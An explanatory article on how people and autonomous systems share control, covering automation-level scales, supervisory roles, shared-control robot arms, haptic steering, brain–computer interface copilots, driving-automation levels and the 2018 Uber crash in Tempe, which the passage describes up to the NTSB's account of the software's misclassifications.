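# How people and autonomous systems share control: participating, supervising and stepping in at other times

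## Human roles and timing: the basic distinctions

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can carry out a task for some time without a person directing each step. Nearly all such systems still rely on people, who may steer alongside the machine, watch it, answer its questions, approve its proposals, set limits for it beforehand or check its work afterwards. Engineers and psychologists have studied these arrangements since at least the 1970s, and lawyers have since joined them. They use terms inconsistently. For example, "human in the loop" can mean a person whose approval the machine needs or a person who only had the chance to object.

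People can contribute to the same task in different ways and at different times. For example, the owner of a lawn can push a mower by hand, or steer a motorised one while its sensors keep it out of the flower bed. A robotic mower can wait for the owner to tap "yes" on a phone before each cut, or send a notice that it will start in ten minutes and start unless the owner cancels. It can also run when nobody is in the garden, on a timetable the owner set in spring, and keep a log that the owner may read later or not at all.

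Ge Wang, who designs computer music instruments at Stanford University, argued in Stanford HAI's *Humans in the Loop* (2019) that designers should start from this variety. Wang proposed thinking of automation as the "selective inclusion of human participation" instead of the removal of people from a task. Wang calls the opposite approach the "Big Red Button," which the user presses to get an answer. A user who dislikes the answer can only start again with different input or rebuild the system. One of Wang's students designed an alternative, a tool that rewrites legal documents in plainer language and has a slider for the amount of jargon. The computer still does the rewriting, but the reader can try several versions and choose one.

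Wang also claimed that a mixed system "can do no worse than fully automated systems", because the person can always leave the decision to the machine. This holds only if the person knows when to do so. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment on a dynamic control task in which performance was significantly worse when person and computer generated the options jointly than when either did so alone, so the stage at which the person takes part also matters.

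### The ten-level scale and the four functions

The best-known list of places where a person might come in is a scale with ten steps. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew it up for underwater vehicles and mechanical arms that people operate from a distance. In the wording that later became usual, the steps run roughly like this:

1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
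2. The computer lays out the possible actions.
3. The computer cuts the possibilities down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one action.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer acts and reports only if its own program selects the event for reporting.
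10. The computer decides and acts with no part for the person.

On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the mower that waits for a tap on the phone is at level 5, and the one that gives ten minutes' notice is at level 6. SKYbrary, an aviation safety site, placed the decision aids then new to air traffic controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance, but its inventors had never intended it as a design guide.

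A single number also can't show how the level of automation differs between a system's functions. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each can range from low to high automation.

Suppose the robotic mower has a camera, a rain sensor and satellite positioning. It gathers nearly all its own information, so it rates high on the first function. It rates fairly high on analysis because it works out how tall the grass is and when the lawn will be dry. For the decision, it proposes a time and waits for the owner's tap, which is level 5. It then drives and cuts unaided, so it rates high on action. A gardening app that uses the same sensors and recommends the same time, but leaves the owner to cut the grass with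 a hand mower, has the same ratings for gathering and analysis. Its decision rating is only one step lower, at 4, but its action rating is at the bottom of the scale. The decision ratings alone would make the two arrangements seem nearly identical.

Some evidence suggests that which function is automated matters to operators. In the control-task experiment, automating the selection among options lowered operators' workload and raised their situation awareness, which is their grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Performance improved only slightly. These results may not carry over to real plants. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed that models of this type may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems, and called for studies closer to the problems of real operating environments. It is safer to use the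 four ratings to describe a machine than to predict how well its operator will perform.

Others object to placing human control and automation at opposite ends of a single scale. Shneiderman (2020) treats them as two separate dimensions and urges designers to aim for a high level of both. Wang's jargon slider is a small example, since the computer does all the rewriting and the reader still controls the result. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the ability to manage without help, which a robot may have in an office but not in the street. Self-directedness is freedom from outside instruction. A mower that could handle any lawn but may start only on command is highly self-sufficient but has little self-directedness.

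The balance of control can also change. Johnson and colleagues use the term "adjustable autonomy" when the robot's independence changes with the situation, prompted by either the person or the robot. In mixed-initiative systems, each party contributes what it does best, and control moves between them. In collaborative control, a method developed by the roboticist Fong, the robot asks a person questions, which the person may or may not answer. Johnson and colleagues point out that the robot does not strictly need this help but is designed to use it when it comes.

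### Gates and switches

Control engineers, who study how a system uses feedback to hold a course or a temperature, sort human roles in their own ways. In *Cyber Physical System Challenges for Human-in-the-Loop Control*, Munir, Stankovic and colleagues (2013) said the first challenge was the lack of a comprehensive understanding of all the types of human-in-the-loop control. They also wanted models of human behaviour and, most important in their view, a way to build those models into the formal methods of feedback control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Control and Cyber–Physical–Human Systems*, Samad (2023) sorted applications from aircraft to power grids into four templates. One places the person in the "plant", the engineers' word for the thing being controlled, and another places the person in the controller. The people in a heated building, who open windows and give off warmth, are part of the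 plant, whereas a technician who adjusts the boiler is part of the controller. In another template, human and machine exercise control in a kind of symbiosis, and in the last, people work within loops that link several agents.

These templates show where a person stands in the system, but not whether the system would have acted without that person. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) bases its classification on the second point. It defines a human as in the loop when the process cannot produce an output without that human's contribution, and as on the loop when the process produces its output by default and the human can prevent, change or override it. The paper compares the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

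On the ten-level scale, the person changes from a gate to a switch between levels 5 and 6, but this looks like just one more small step. At level 5 the computer needs the person's approval, so the person is a gate. At level 6 the person is a switch, with a limited time to veto the action. If the mower's owner has left the phone in a drawer, the mower stays off at level 5 but starts at level 6. Silence counts as refusal with an approval prompt (a request that a person allow or refuse one action before the machine carries it out), but as consent with a veto window.

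A machine's fallback is what it does when no person answers or takes over. It can wait or go ahead, and neither is safer in general. A mower can wait a week with little harm, but a car heading for an obstacle cannot wait for permission to brake.

The test is about what causes the output, regardless of how closely the person pays attention. Baum and Laux insist that a mandatory sign-off remains a gate even if the person clicks "approve" every time without reading. A gate in a system's design is therefore weak evidence that anyone is checking the outputs. A watcher who sees nothing wrong and does nothing has no causal effect on that output, even if they would have intervened had it been faulty. Baum and Laux count such watching as a large part of good oversight.

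A person's role also depends on which process is being considered. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct it, so the driver is neither in nor on the loop for braking, at least at that moment.

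The broader terms "participatory" and "supervisory" cover the roles between these cases. A person has a participatory role when they supply an input, such as a steering command or an approval, that the system needs or uses to produce its action. A person has a supervisory role when the system acts by default and the person watches and can correct or stop it. "Participatory" is broader than "in the loop". It includes someone who answers a robot's question, even if the robot would have carried on without the answer. It also includes someone in shared control, where human and machine commands act on the same movement at the same time, as with the steered mower that holds back from the flower bed. In a takeover, by contrast, control passes from the machine to a person while the task is running.

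### When the person's input comes

"Participatory" and "supervisory" describe what a person's input does, while "synchronous" and "asynchronous" describe when it arrives. Person and machine work synchronously when both are engaged at the same time, so that the person can affect the action under way. They work asynchronously when they are engaged at different times, as when the person leaves instructions beforehand, answers queued questions, or reviews the results later. Either role can be synchronous or asynchronous.

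| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| **Participatory** | The owner steers while the sensors hold the mower off the flower bed | The mower sends a question at night and stays parked until the owner answers at breakfast |
| **Supervisory** | The owner sits on the terrace with a stop button | The owner reads the log on Sunday and shortens the timetable |

One owner's actions in a single week could fall into all four cells. Some actions are harder to classify. If the mower cannot start without a timetable, writing the timetable is participation done in advance. Drawing a forbidden zone around the pond is supervision, because it only restrains a machine that would run anyway.

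Baum and Laux divide the timing differently, and only for people on the loop. A synchronous overseer watches in real time and can step in at once. An asynchronous overseer reviews logs daily or weekly and can change the system's future behaviour, but not decisions already made. An anticipatory overseer sets limits before the system operates. For example, a driver can adjust the sensitivity of the emergency brake to influence an event that happens too quickly to interrupt. Because every design choice constrains later behaviour, Baum and Laux add conditions to keep this category from covering all of engineering. The limits must concern a live process in a particular setting, and the person must be able to inspect the results and revise the limits.

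Baum and Laux use "asynchronous" more narrowly than the table does, and the cases below follow the table. If a system makes a batch of decisions overnight and an official reviews them in the morning before any takes effect, the wider usage counts this as asynchronous because the official and the machine worked at different times. Baum and Laux call it "synchronous with latency", because the official can still stop each decision. They care less about when the review happens than about whether the output has already taken effect. Their distinction is useful under the wider usage too, since "someone reviews it later" can describe either a check that can prevent harm or one that can only find it.

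One person also routinely holds several roles. Sheridan, writing for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), counted planning the automatic operation, programming the computer and monitoring the work as parts of supervision, which therefore begins well before the machine starts. Baum and Laux warn that someone who is both gate and overseer may lack the distance to judge a process they help to run. They suggest that a second, independent person review the overall pattern of decisions. Where that is impractical, the system can at least show the operator when an independent benchmark differs from the operator's judgement.

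In remote assistance, a person sends advice or answers to a vehicle or robot that keeps driving itself, while in remote driving the person steers it from a distance. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can run effectively at once. It tends to be larger when the machines rarely need attention and can wait for it.

Baum and Laux add a dimension separate from position and timing, which is whether the person's judgement is independent of the machine. They use the term complementary intelligence for cases such as a judge who weighs a computer's risk score against the rest of the case and could have reached the same view without it. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay could not have formed the same judgement without it, which they call hybrid intelligence. The distinction is a matter of degree and matters most for supervisors. In their example,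 a clinician who oversees an alarm system in intensive care has gradually adopted the way its models assess danger. The clinician can still override the alarms but has become a less independent check on them. A related and better-studied problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong.

### What automation leaves to people

All these classifications assume that a person is available to fill a role. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines whether a person can fill it, focusing mainly on industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the operator away. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, plus the duty to watch the machine and take over when it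 fails.

Operators need practice to keep the skills required for taking over. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around its target. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than usual but have had less practice. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

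An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, and must either act on very little information or delay acting to find out more. In present-day terms, the operator has poor situation awareness at takeover and needs time to build it.

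Watching an automated system is also hard, because people get worse at detecting rare events as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge, citing earlier experiments, put the limit of effective visual attention at about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect the events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Keeping a written log does not help much, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

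Bainbridge argues from other people's studies and some plant experience, and reports no new experiment. She does not argue against automation, and cites work in which manual control did better on a single simple control loop but an autopilot did better in a busier cockpit simulator. Her practical remedies include letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator, and building automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. The systems that fail least may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get almost no practice on the job.

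Bainbridge's advice on emergencies depends on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. If a failure unfolds within seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. An aircraft in flight cannot simply be shut down, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it.

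The label "human in the loop" does not by itself specify how a person and a machine share control. A full description also states who acts, whether the machine can act without a person's approval, and who can stop it. It includes how long that person has to notice the problem, understand it and intervene, and what happens if nobody responds. For example, a mower that notifies its owner ten minutes before starting can act without approval, but the owner can stop it. The owner has ten minutes, minus the time it takes to see the notice on their phone, and the mower starts if they don't respond.

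## Robots that combine human and machine commands

Some people who cannot use their own arms use a robot arm, often fixed to a wheelchair, to pick up a cup or bring food to their mouth. Steering it is slow. The robot's hand can move in three directions and turn in three ways, but an ordinary joystick has only two axes, so the user has to keep pressing a button to switch between, say, moving the hand sideways and tilting it. Eating is among the tasks that matter most to users, but *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) cites interviews which found that they generally don't try to use the robot arm to eat, because it takes too much effort. Brain signals are noisier than a joystick's and carry even fewer distinct commands.

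Shared control reduces this effort by having a computer supply part of the movement. In a cycle that repeats many times a second, the computer reads the joystick or decodes a command from the user's brain signals. It infers the user's goal from the commands so far, for example which of two objects on a table they are reaching for. It then calculates its own command for moving the hand towards that goal, combines it with the user's, and sends the result to the motors. The user sees the hand move and adjusts their command. The user's role is participatory and synchronous, since their commands help produce the movement while it is under way. Many roboticists call this arrangement "shared autonomy".

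### The blending rule

The simplest way to combine the two commands is a weighted average:

u = (1 − a)·h + a·r

Here h is the human's command, r is the machine's command, u is the command the motors receive, and a is the machine's share, a number between 0 and 1. The user has full control when a = 0, and the joystick has no effect when a = 1.

Suppose the user pushes the joystick to the right, so that h = (1, 0), which means full speed to the right and none forward. The computer has inferred that the user wants a cup that is ahead and to the right, and its command is r = (0.6, 0.8). With a = 0.5, the sideways part is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the forward part is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The hand therefore moves along (0.8, 0.4), a direction between the two commands, and about a tenth slower than it would under either command alone, because the commands partly cancel.

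Two equal and opposite commands would cancel at a = 0.5, and the arm would stop. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) proved in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* that some other push on the joystick will always move the arm, unless the machine cancels every possible input or holds full control while standing still. They also showed that many older kinds of assistance are special cases of the rule. For example, an arm that completes the grasp by itself once it is close to an object switches from a = 0 to a = 1 at that point. The rule is also common in powered wheelchairs, where r usually comes from a program that steers around obstacles.

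### Inferring the goal and setting the machine's share

The machine's command is useful only if the machine has correctly identified the user's goal. The crudest guess is that the user wants the object nearest to the hand. Dragan and Srinivasa compared this with a method that also uses the path the hand has already taken. For each object, the second method calculates how far out of the way the user has gone if that object is the goal.

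Suppose the hand has travelled 30 cm and is now 30 cm from a cup and 52 cm from a bottle. The cup was 50 cm from the starting point in a straight line, so a user who wants the cup has taken a 10 cm detour. The bottle was 80 cm away, so a user who wants the bottle has taken a detour of only 2 cm. The bottle is therefore the more likely goal, even though the cup is nearer. In the method's formula, the probability of a goal falls exponentially with the length of the detour. If it falls by a factor of e for every 10 cm, and both objects were equally likely at the start, the weights are e^−1 ≈ 0.37 for the cup and e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82 for the bottle. This gives the bottle a probability of about 69%.

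When Dragan and Srinivasa ran both methods on recordings of people steering a robot, the path-based method picked the right object for significantly more of each movement. It was weaker when one object stood behind another, because a path to the far object then also looks like a good path to the near one. Some participants also steered in ways that a simple formula for scoring paths doesn't capture, such as moving one joint of the arm at a time.

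Dragan and Srinivasa proposed that the machine's share of control should rise with its confidence, meaning how likely the inferred goal is to be correct. Their simplest measure is c = max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the inferred goal and D is a cut-off distance. With D = 40 cm, confidence is zero until the hand comes within 40 cm of the object, then rises to 0.25 at 30 cm and 0.75 at 10 cm. The designer must also choose how quickly the machine's share rises with c. "Timid" assistance increases gradually and levels off before the machine has full control, while "aggressive" assistance takes full control as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

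Dragan and Srinivasa tested both with eight students, who steered a robot arm by moving their own arms, which a body-tracking system followed. In each task, the student had to grasp the farther of two objects on a table. In half of the tasks, the researchers gave the robot the correct goal. In the other half, the robot assumed that the goal was the nearest object, so it was wrong until the student had moved some way towards the other one. A wrong goal added about 30 seconds to a task. Aggressive help was faster for every student when the reach was hard and the goal was right, but slower when the goal was wrong. They estimated that aggressive help saves time overall only if the machine is wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This estimate is rough because it comes from eight people and two objects, but it shows that the right share of control depends on the machine's error rate as well as on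 its confidence in the case at hand.

When the arm headed for the wrong object, students easily noticed and quickly pushed the other way. This lowered the machine's confidence, which reduced its share of control, so the arm began to follow the students again. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), a longer version of the work, Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the machine's share should also depend on confidence in the user, and even on who the user is.

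### How an average of two safe commands can cause a collision

Blending can fail even when both commands are good. Suppose a pillar stands directly in front of a powered wheelchair. The user steers to the left of it, with h = (−0.6, 0.8), and the computer steers to the right, with r = (0.6, 0.8). Either command alone would avoid the pillar. Blending them equally (a = 0.5) gives (0, 0.8), which drives the wheelchair straight into the pillar.

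Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, used probability to show that weighted averaging is the best choice if the machine's estimate of where to go has a single peak, with one best path and steadily worse ones on either side. The machine's share is then a = γ/(σ + γ), where σ measures how spread out the machine's estimate is and γ measures how far the machine may depart from the user's command. A sharp estimate gives the machine a larger share, and a small γ gives the user more control. But a pillar creates two peaks, one on each side of it, and the average can fall between them.

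In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found the same failure using a program that searches for simulated situations in which a robot arm performs badly. The blended commands led to collisions even when the simulated user steered almost perfectly.

A safeguard can override the blend when a collision is near, but this can create other problems. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) gives the example of a robot in a crowded hallway. The safeguard overrides the operator and swerves the robot towards the edge of the hallway, which leaves it in a precarious position. It also discards anything the operator noticed that the robot's sensors missed, such as a gap about to open in the crowd. The paper's alternative is to keep several possible routes under consideration and favour the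 one that best matches the operator's command. In the pillar example, such a system would help the user pass on the left.

### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending may also give no help during the hardest part of a task if the machine waits until it is confident about a single goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) instead have the robot consider all the possible goals at once. For each possible movement, the robot estimates how much effort would remain if each goal were the right one. It weights these estimates by how likely each goal is and chooses the movement with the lowest expected effort.

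Imagine a fork that is the same distance from two bites of food, one ahead to the left and one ahead to the right. The costs in this table are invented for illustration:

| Next movement | Cost if the user wants the left bite | Cost if the user wants the right bite | Expected cost at 50% left | Expected cost at 90% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Towards the left bite | 5 | 9 | 7 | 5.4 |
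| Towards the right bite | 9 | 5 | 7 | 8.6 |

When both bites are equally likely, moving straight ahead is best because it helps either way. A machine that waited until it was confident would do nothing at this point. Once the probability of the left bite is above 75%, moving towards it is best on average.

An exact solution would also have to account for everything the robot might learn later, which is too much to compute. The method therefore assumes that the goal will become known at the next step, a shortcut called hindsight optimisation. This makes it fast enough to update the movement 50 times a second. It also means that the robot never moves just to find out what the user wants. Users would probably find such movements annoying. The probabilities come only from the user's inputs, because if the robot's own movements counted as evidence, every step it took towards the cup would make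 the cup seem more likely to be the goal.

The two methods also behave differently when the user lets go of the joystick. With blending, the arm stays still if confidence is zero. With the expected-cost method, it keeps moving to the position that best serves all the goals, and stops there until the user indicates one.

Javdani and colleagues compared the methods in a study of ten people with experience in robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each method. They were significantly faster with the expected-cost method and moved the joysticks less, but they felt significantly less in control. When asked which method they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (expected cost), they leaned towards blending with an average answer of 2.9, although with so few people this was not statistically significant. One participant had become faster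 with practice but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Some of those who preferred blending had often been pushing against the robot, which suggests that its strategy differed from theirs.

For a harder task in their 2017 paper, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 and analysed the results of 22. Participants used a two-axis joystick and a mode button to control a commercially available assistive arm and line up a fork above one of three bites of food. They then held down a button, and the robot speared the bite and served it. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, the expected-cost method and full automation, in which the robot chose the bite.

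This time the expected-cost method was faster and more successful than both blending and unaided steering, and users liked it more than blending. Eight of the 22 participants never had to switch modes with it. Blending was not significantly faster than unaided steering. For 69% of the time, its confidence in the predicted goal was too low for it to help, and the difficult part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start. Full automation was the fastest, but it was no more successful than the expected-cost method, partly because that method let users correct small errors in where the camera had located the food. Full automation also ignored users' choice of food, and one participant complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

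The difference between the two studies fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people value strong assistance on hard tasks and are divided about it on easy ones. But the studies differed in their participants as well as their tasks, and nobody in the feeding study had a disability that would make them need such an arm.

In Fontaine and Nikolaidis's simulations, the expected-cost method avoided the obstacle collisions that blending caused, but it sometimes stopped at the wrong object. If two bottles stood one behind the other and the user wanted the far one, the arm could stop at the near one even when the user's commands were almost perfect. This happened because the cost in the formula dropped close to any object, which made the near bottle seem much more likely to be the target. The machine's command then cancelled the simulated user's gentle push. A real user could free the arm by pushing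 as hard as possible, but would have to "fight" the robot. Removing the drop from the formula solved the problem in the cases the researchers examined, but the drop also helps users line up the hand with an object.

### Haptic shared control

In haptic shared control, the user and a motor both act on the same control, such as a steering wheel, and the vehicle follows the position of that control. The user can therefore feel what the machine is doing, whereas users of the systems above find out by watching the robot move.

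A simple version of shared steering works like a spring. The computer calculates a steering angle, and a motor pulls the steering wheel towards it with a force that grows with the difference between that angle and the wheel's current position. Suppose the motor applies 0.2 newton-metres of torque (turning force) for each degree of difference. If the computer's angle is 10 degrees to the left of the wheel's position, the driver feels a pull of 2 newton-metres to the left. A driver who agrees can let the wheel turn, while one who has seen a cyclist on the left can hold it still by pushing equally hard to the right. Designers limit the motor's strength so that an ordinary driver can always overpower it.

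The spring's strength has much the same effect as the machine's share in the blending rule, but here the driver can change the balance at any moment by gripping more firmly or relaxing. If the driver and the machine steer opposite ways around an obstacle, their efforts can still cancel out and leave the wheel straight. But the driver feels the disagreement at once, before the car has moved far, and can push harder.

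Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested this kind of steering in *Sharing Control With Haptics* (2012). In a driving simulator, 42 people of varying age and experience drove through curves with and without the motor's guidance. With guidance, their largest sideways error was 11% smaller, and they reversed steering direction 16% less often. The automatic controller alone reduced the largest error by 35%, but the driver could only watch. Haptic guidance therefore gave up some accuracy to keep the driver steering, which avoids some of the problems of a sudden takeover. However, a simulator study of curves is weak evidence of how drivers would respond if the guidance pulled the wrong way in traffic.

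### Recent systems and AI copilots

*Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 review by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, covers 195 papers published from 2020 to 2024 in three leading robotics venues. Assistive robots were the most common application (49 papers). Joysticks, keyboards and similar devices were the most common input (54 papers), followed by haptic devices (44), while 23 papers used signals from the body, such as muscle or brain activity. Blending was still widely used (32 papers), but more papers (41) used optimisation, in which the computer searches for the movement that best satisfies several aims at once, such as staying close to the user's command and avoiding collisions.

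The evidence about users is limited, despite the number of papers. In 41 of the 195 papers, fewer than two people tested the system, usually meaning there was no formal user study. Among the rest, the median number of participants was ten. Tasks and measures also varied so much that methods are hard to compare, and Hagenow and colleagues call for shared benchmarks.

Hagenow and colleagues also describe a newer approach in which a generative AI model learns from many demonstrations what sensible robot movements look like. One such method treats the user's command as a noisy version of a good movement and has the model remove the noise. Another lets the user steer a trained model with a sketch of the path or a small push on the arm. These models can represent passing left and passing right as separate possibilities, which a simple average cannot do. But Hagenow and colleagues consider them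 brittle in unfamiliar settings, and researchers are still working out how to measure when a model is uncertain enough to need a person's help.

AI assistance has also made brain signals more useful as an input. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), Lee and colleagues used a cap of electrodes to record brain activity without surgery. According to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of the field, a neural network first extracted patterns from the signals. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating values from noisy measurements, then inferred the intended movement from these patterns. An AI "copilot" helped complete the movement.

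UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a study of four people, three with no motor impairment and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets on a screen and held it on each for at least half a second. In the other, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to set places on a table, while the AI copilot used a camera to locate objects.

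The copilot multiplied the rate at which participants hit the targets by 2.1 for those without paralysis and by 3.9 for the paralysed participant. That participant also succeeded in 93% of attempts at the block task. The task was impossible for them without the copilot, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Special Education Today. These gains are large, but the largest come from one person, whose paralysis did not affect the arms. The success rate also doesn't measure how much of the work the person did. An arm that can see the blocks needs little more from its user than a choice of block and destination, though that choice still matters, as it did for the participant who wanted the marshmallow.

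The tests took place in a prepared setting, and the review calls for trials with unknown targets and changing surroundings. The University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) reports that one of the study's authors expects copilots built on more general models to be better at inferring what users want.

### The sense of control

Assistance can weaken a user's "sense of agency", psychologists' term for the feeling of being in control of one's own actions and their results. Participants in the feeding study felt most in control when steering unaided, followed by blending, the expected-cost method and full automation, and every pairwise difference was significant. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, attribute much of the problem to poor goal inference.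 Accurate help can feel like an extension of the user's own will, but the user and the machine work against each other when the help is inaccurate.

Dragan and Srinivasa cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which people with spinal cord injuries preferred manual control of an assistive arm to an automatic mode. The two modes took about the same time, so these users gained little by giving up control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes a similar preference for more control among users of brain-controlled systems, even though highly automated ones can perform better.

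People who feel in control of a robot are not always controlling it. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants followed the robot's movements in the aggressive mode without realising that they were no longer steering, because the robot was doing what they had intended anyway. People also judge failures differently depending on their part in them. In the feeding study, five of the eight people who missed a bite under full automation criticised the algorithm, but only two of the 19 who missed one while steering unaided commented on their own performance.

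A robot can let users choose how much help they get. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes a project in which people with and without spinal cord injuries gave spoken instructions to adjust how an assistive device shared control with them. This accommodates differences in ability and preference, though users may choose a setting that feels better but works less well.

Another approach is to divide the task so that the person controls the parts they care about. In *Shared Control of Bimanual Robotic Limbs With a Brain-Machine Interface for Self-Feeding*, two robot arms handle a knife and fork mostly on their own, while the user's brain signals determine things like which food to eat and how large a piece to cut. The design was a proof of concept, and it depends on the robot doing the rest of the task reliably.

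Designers can also make the machine's behaviour easier to understand and resist. Hagenow and colleagues cite work in which touch signals showing how much the robot was doing improved users' experience. Javdani and colleagues suggest reducing assistance when a user seems to be making fine adjustments, because their system kept moving the fork back to the wrong place when some people tried to correct it.

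Practice may help too. One participant in the grasping study disliked the expected-cost method at first but came to prefer it slightly after learning how it behaved. Most experiments in the field last less than an hour, so they can't show whether such changes of preference are common or what happens over months of use. Hagenow and colleagues suggest that a person whose robot makes good coffee and terrible tea might start drinking more coffee. That person might feel in full control of the robot's movements even as its abilities gradually changed what they chose to do.

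## Partly automated cars

With haptic steering, the driver and a motor turn the same wheel together. Many cars on sale steer, accelerate and brake themselves, but the driver must supervise. Engineers classify such cars on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). SAE International (2018), a standards body for the vehicle industry, defines each level by what the person and the system do, both in normal driving and when the automation fails or reaches its limits. For the person in the driver's seat, the biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3.

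A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road throughout. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group, describes this driver as always ready to take control "with or without warning". A Level 3 system does all the driving under certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The driver may then look away but must take over when the car issues a "request to intervene". In SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, this driver is the "fallback-ready user".

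| | Level 2 | Level 3, while engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The car |
| What prompts a takeover | Whatever the driver notices, or an alert if there is one | A request from the car, or an obvious fault |
| Fallback | The driver, immediately | The driver, after the request |
| If the driver does nothing | The car may drive on into the hazard | Depends on the design; some cars stop by themselves |

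A Level 2 driver supervises the car in real time. A Level 3 driver does not have to supervise until the car signals them to take over, and then has to resume driving within seconds. A Level 4 car handles the fallback itself. The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 is somewhat blurred, because a Level 3 car may also have some automatic fallback. SAE's 2021 revision clarified this point, according to the manufacturing magazine Assembly.

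### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the test operator, was in the driver's seat. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, classes the car as Level 3, while federal investigators said it was intended to be Level 4, because Uber designed it to drive a mapped route by itself. But the software was unfinished, so Vasquez had to watch constantly and step in without being asked, as a Level 2 driver must.

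The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and it does not assign legal blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline, based on the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 m ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path. |
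| 5.2 to 2.7 | 72 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other". |
| 2.6 | 72 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one, then one travelling along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | 70 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane. The software plans to steer around it. |
| 1.2 | 70 | The software again sees a bicycle, now directly in its path. It is too late to steer around it, and a one-second hold on braking begins. |
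| 0.2 | 65 | The hold ends. An alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | 63 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel, which switches the system off. |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software failed to predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a likely goal for a pedestrian, although operators told investigators that they often encountered people doing this.

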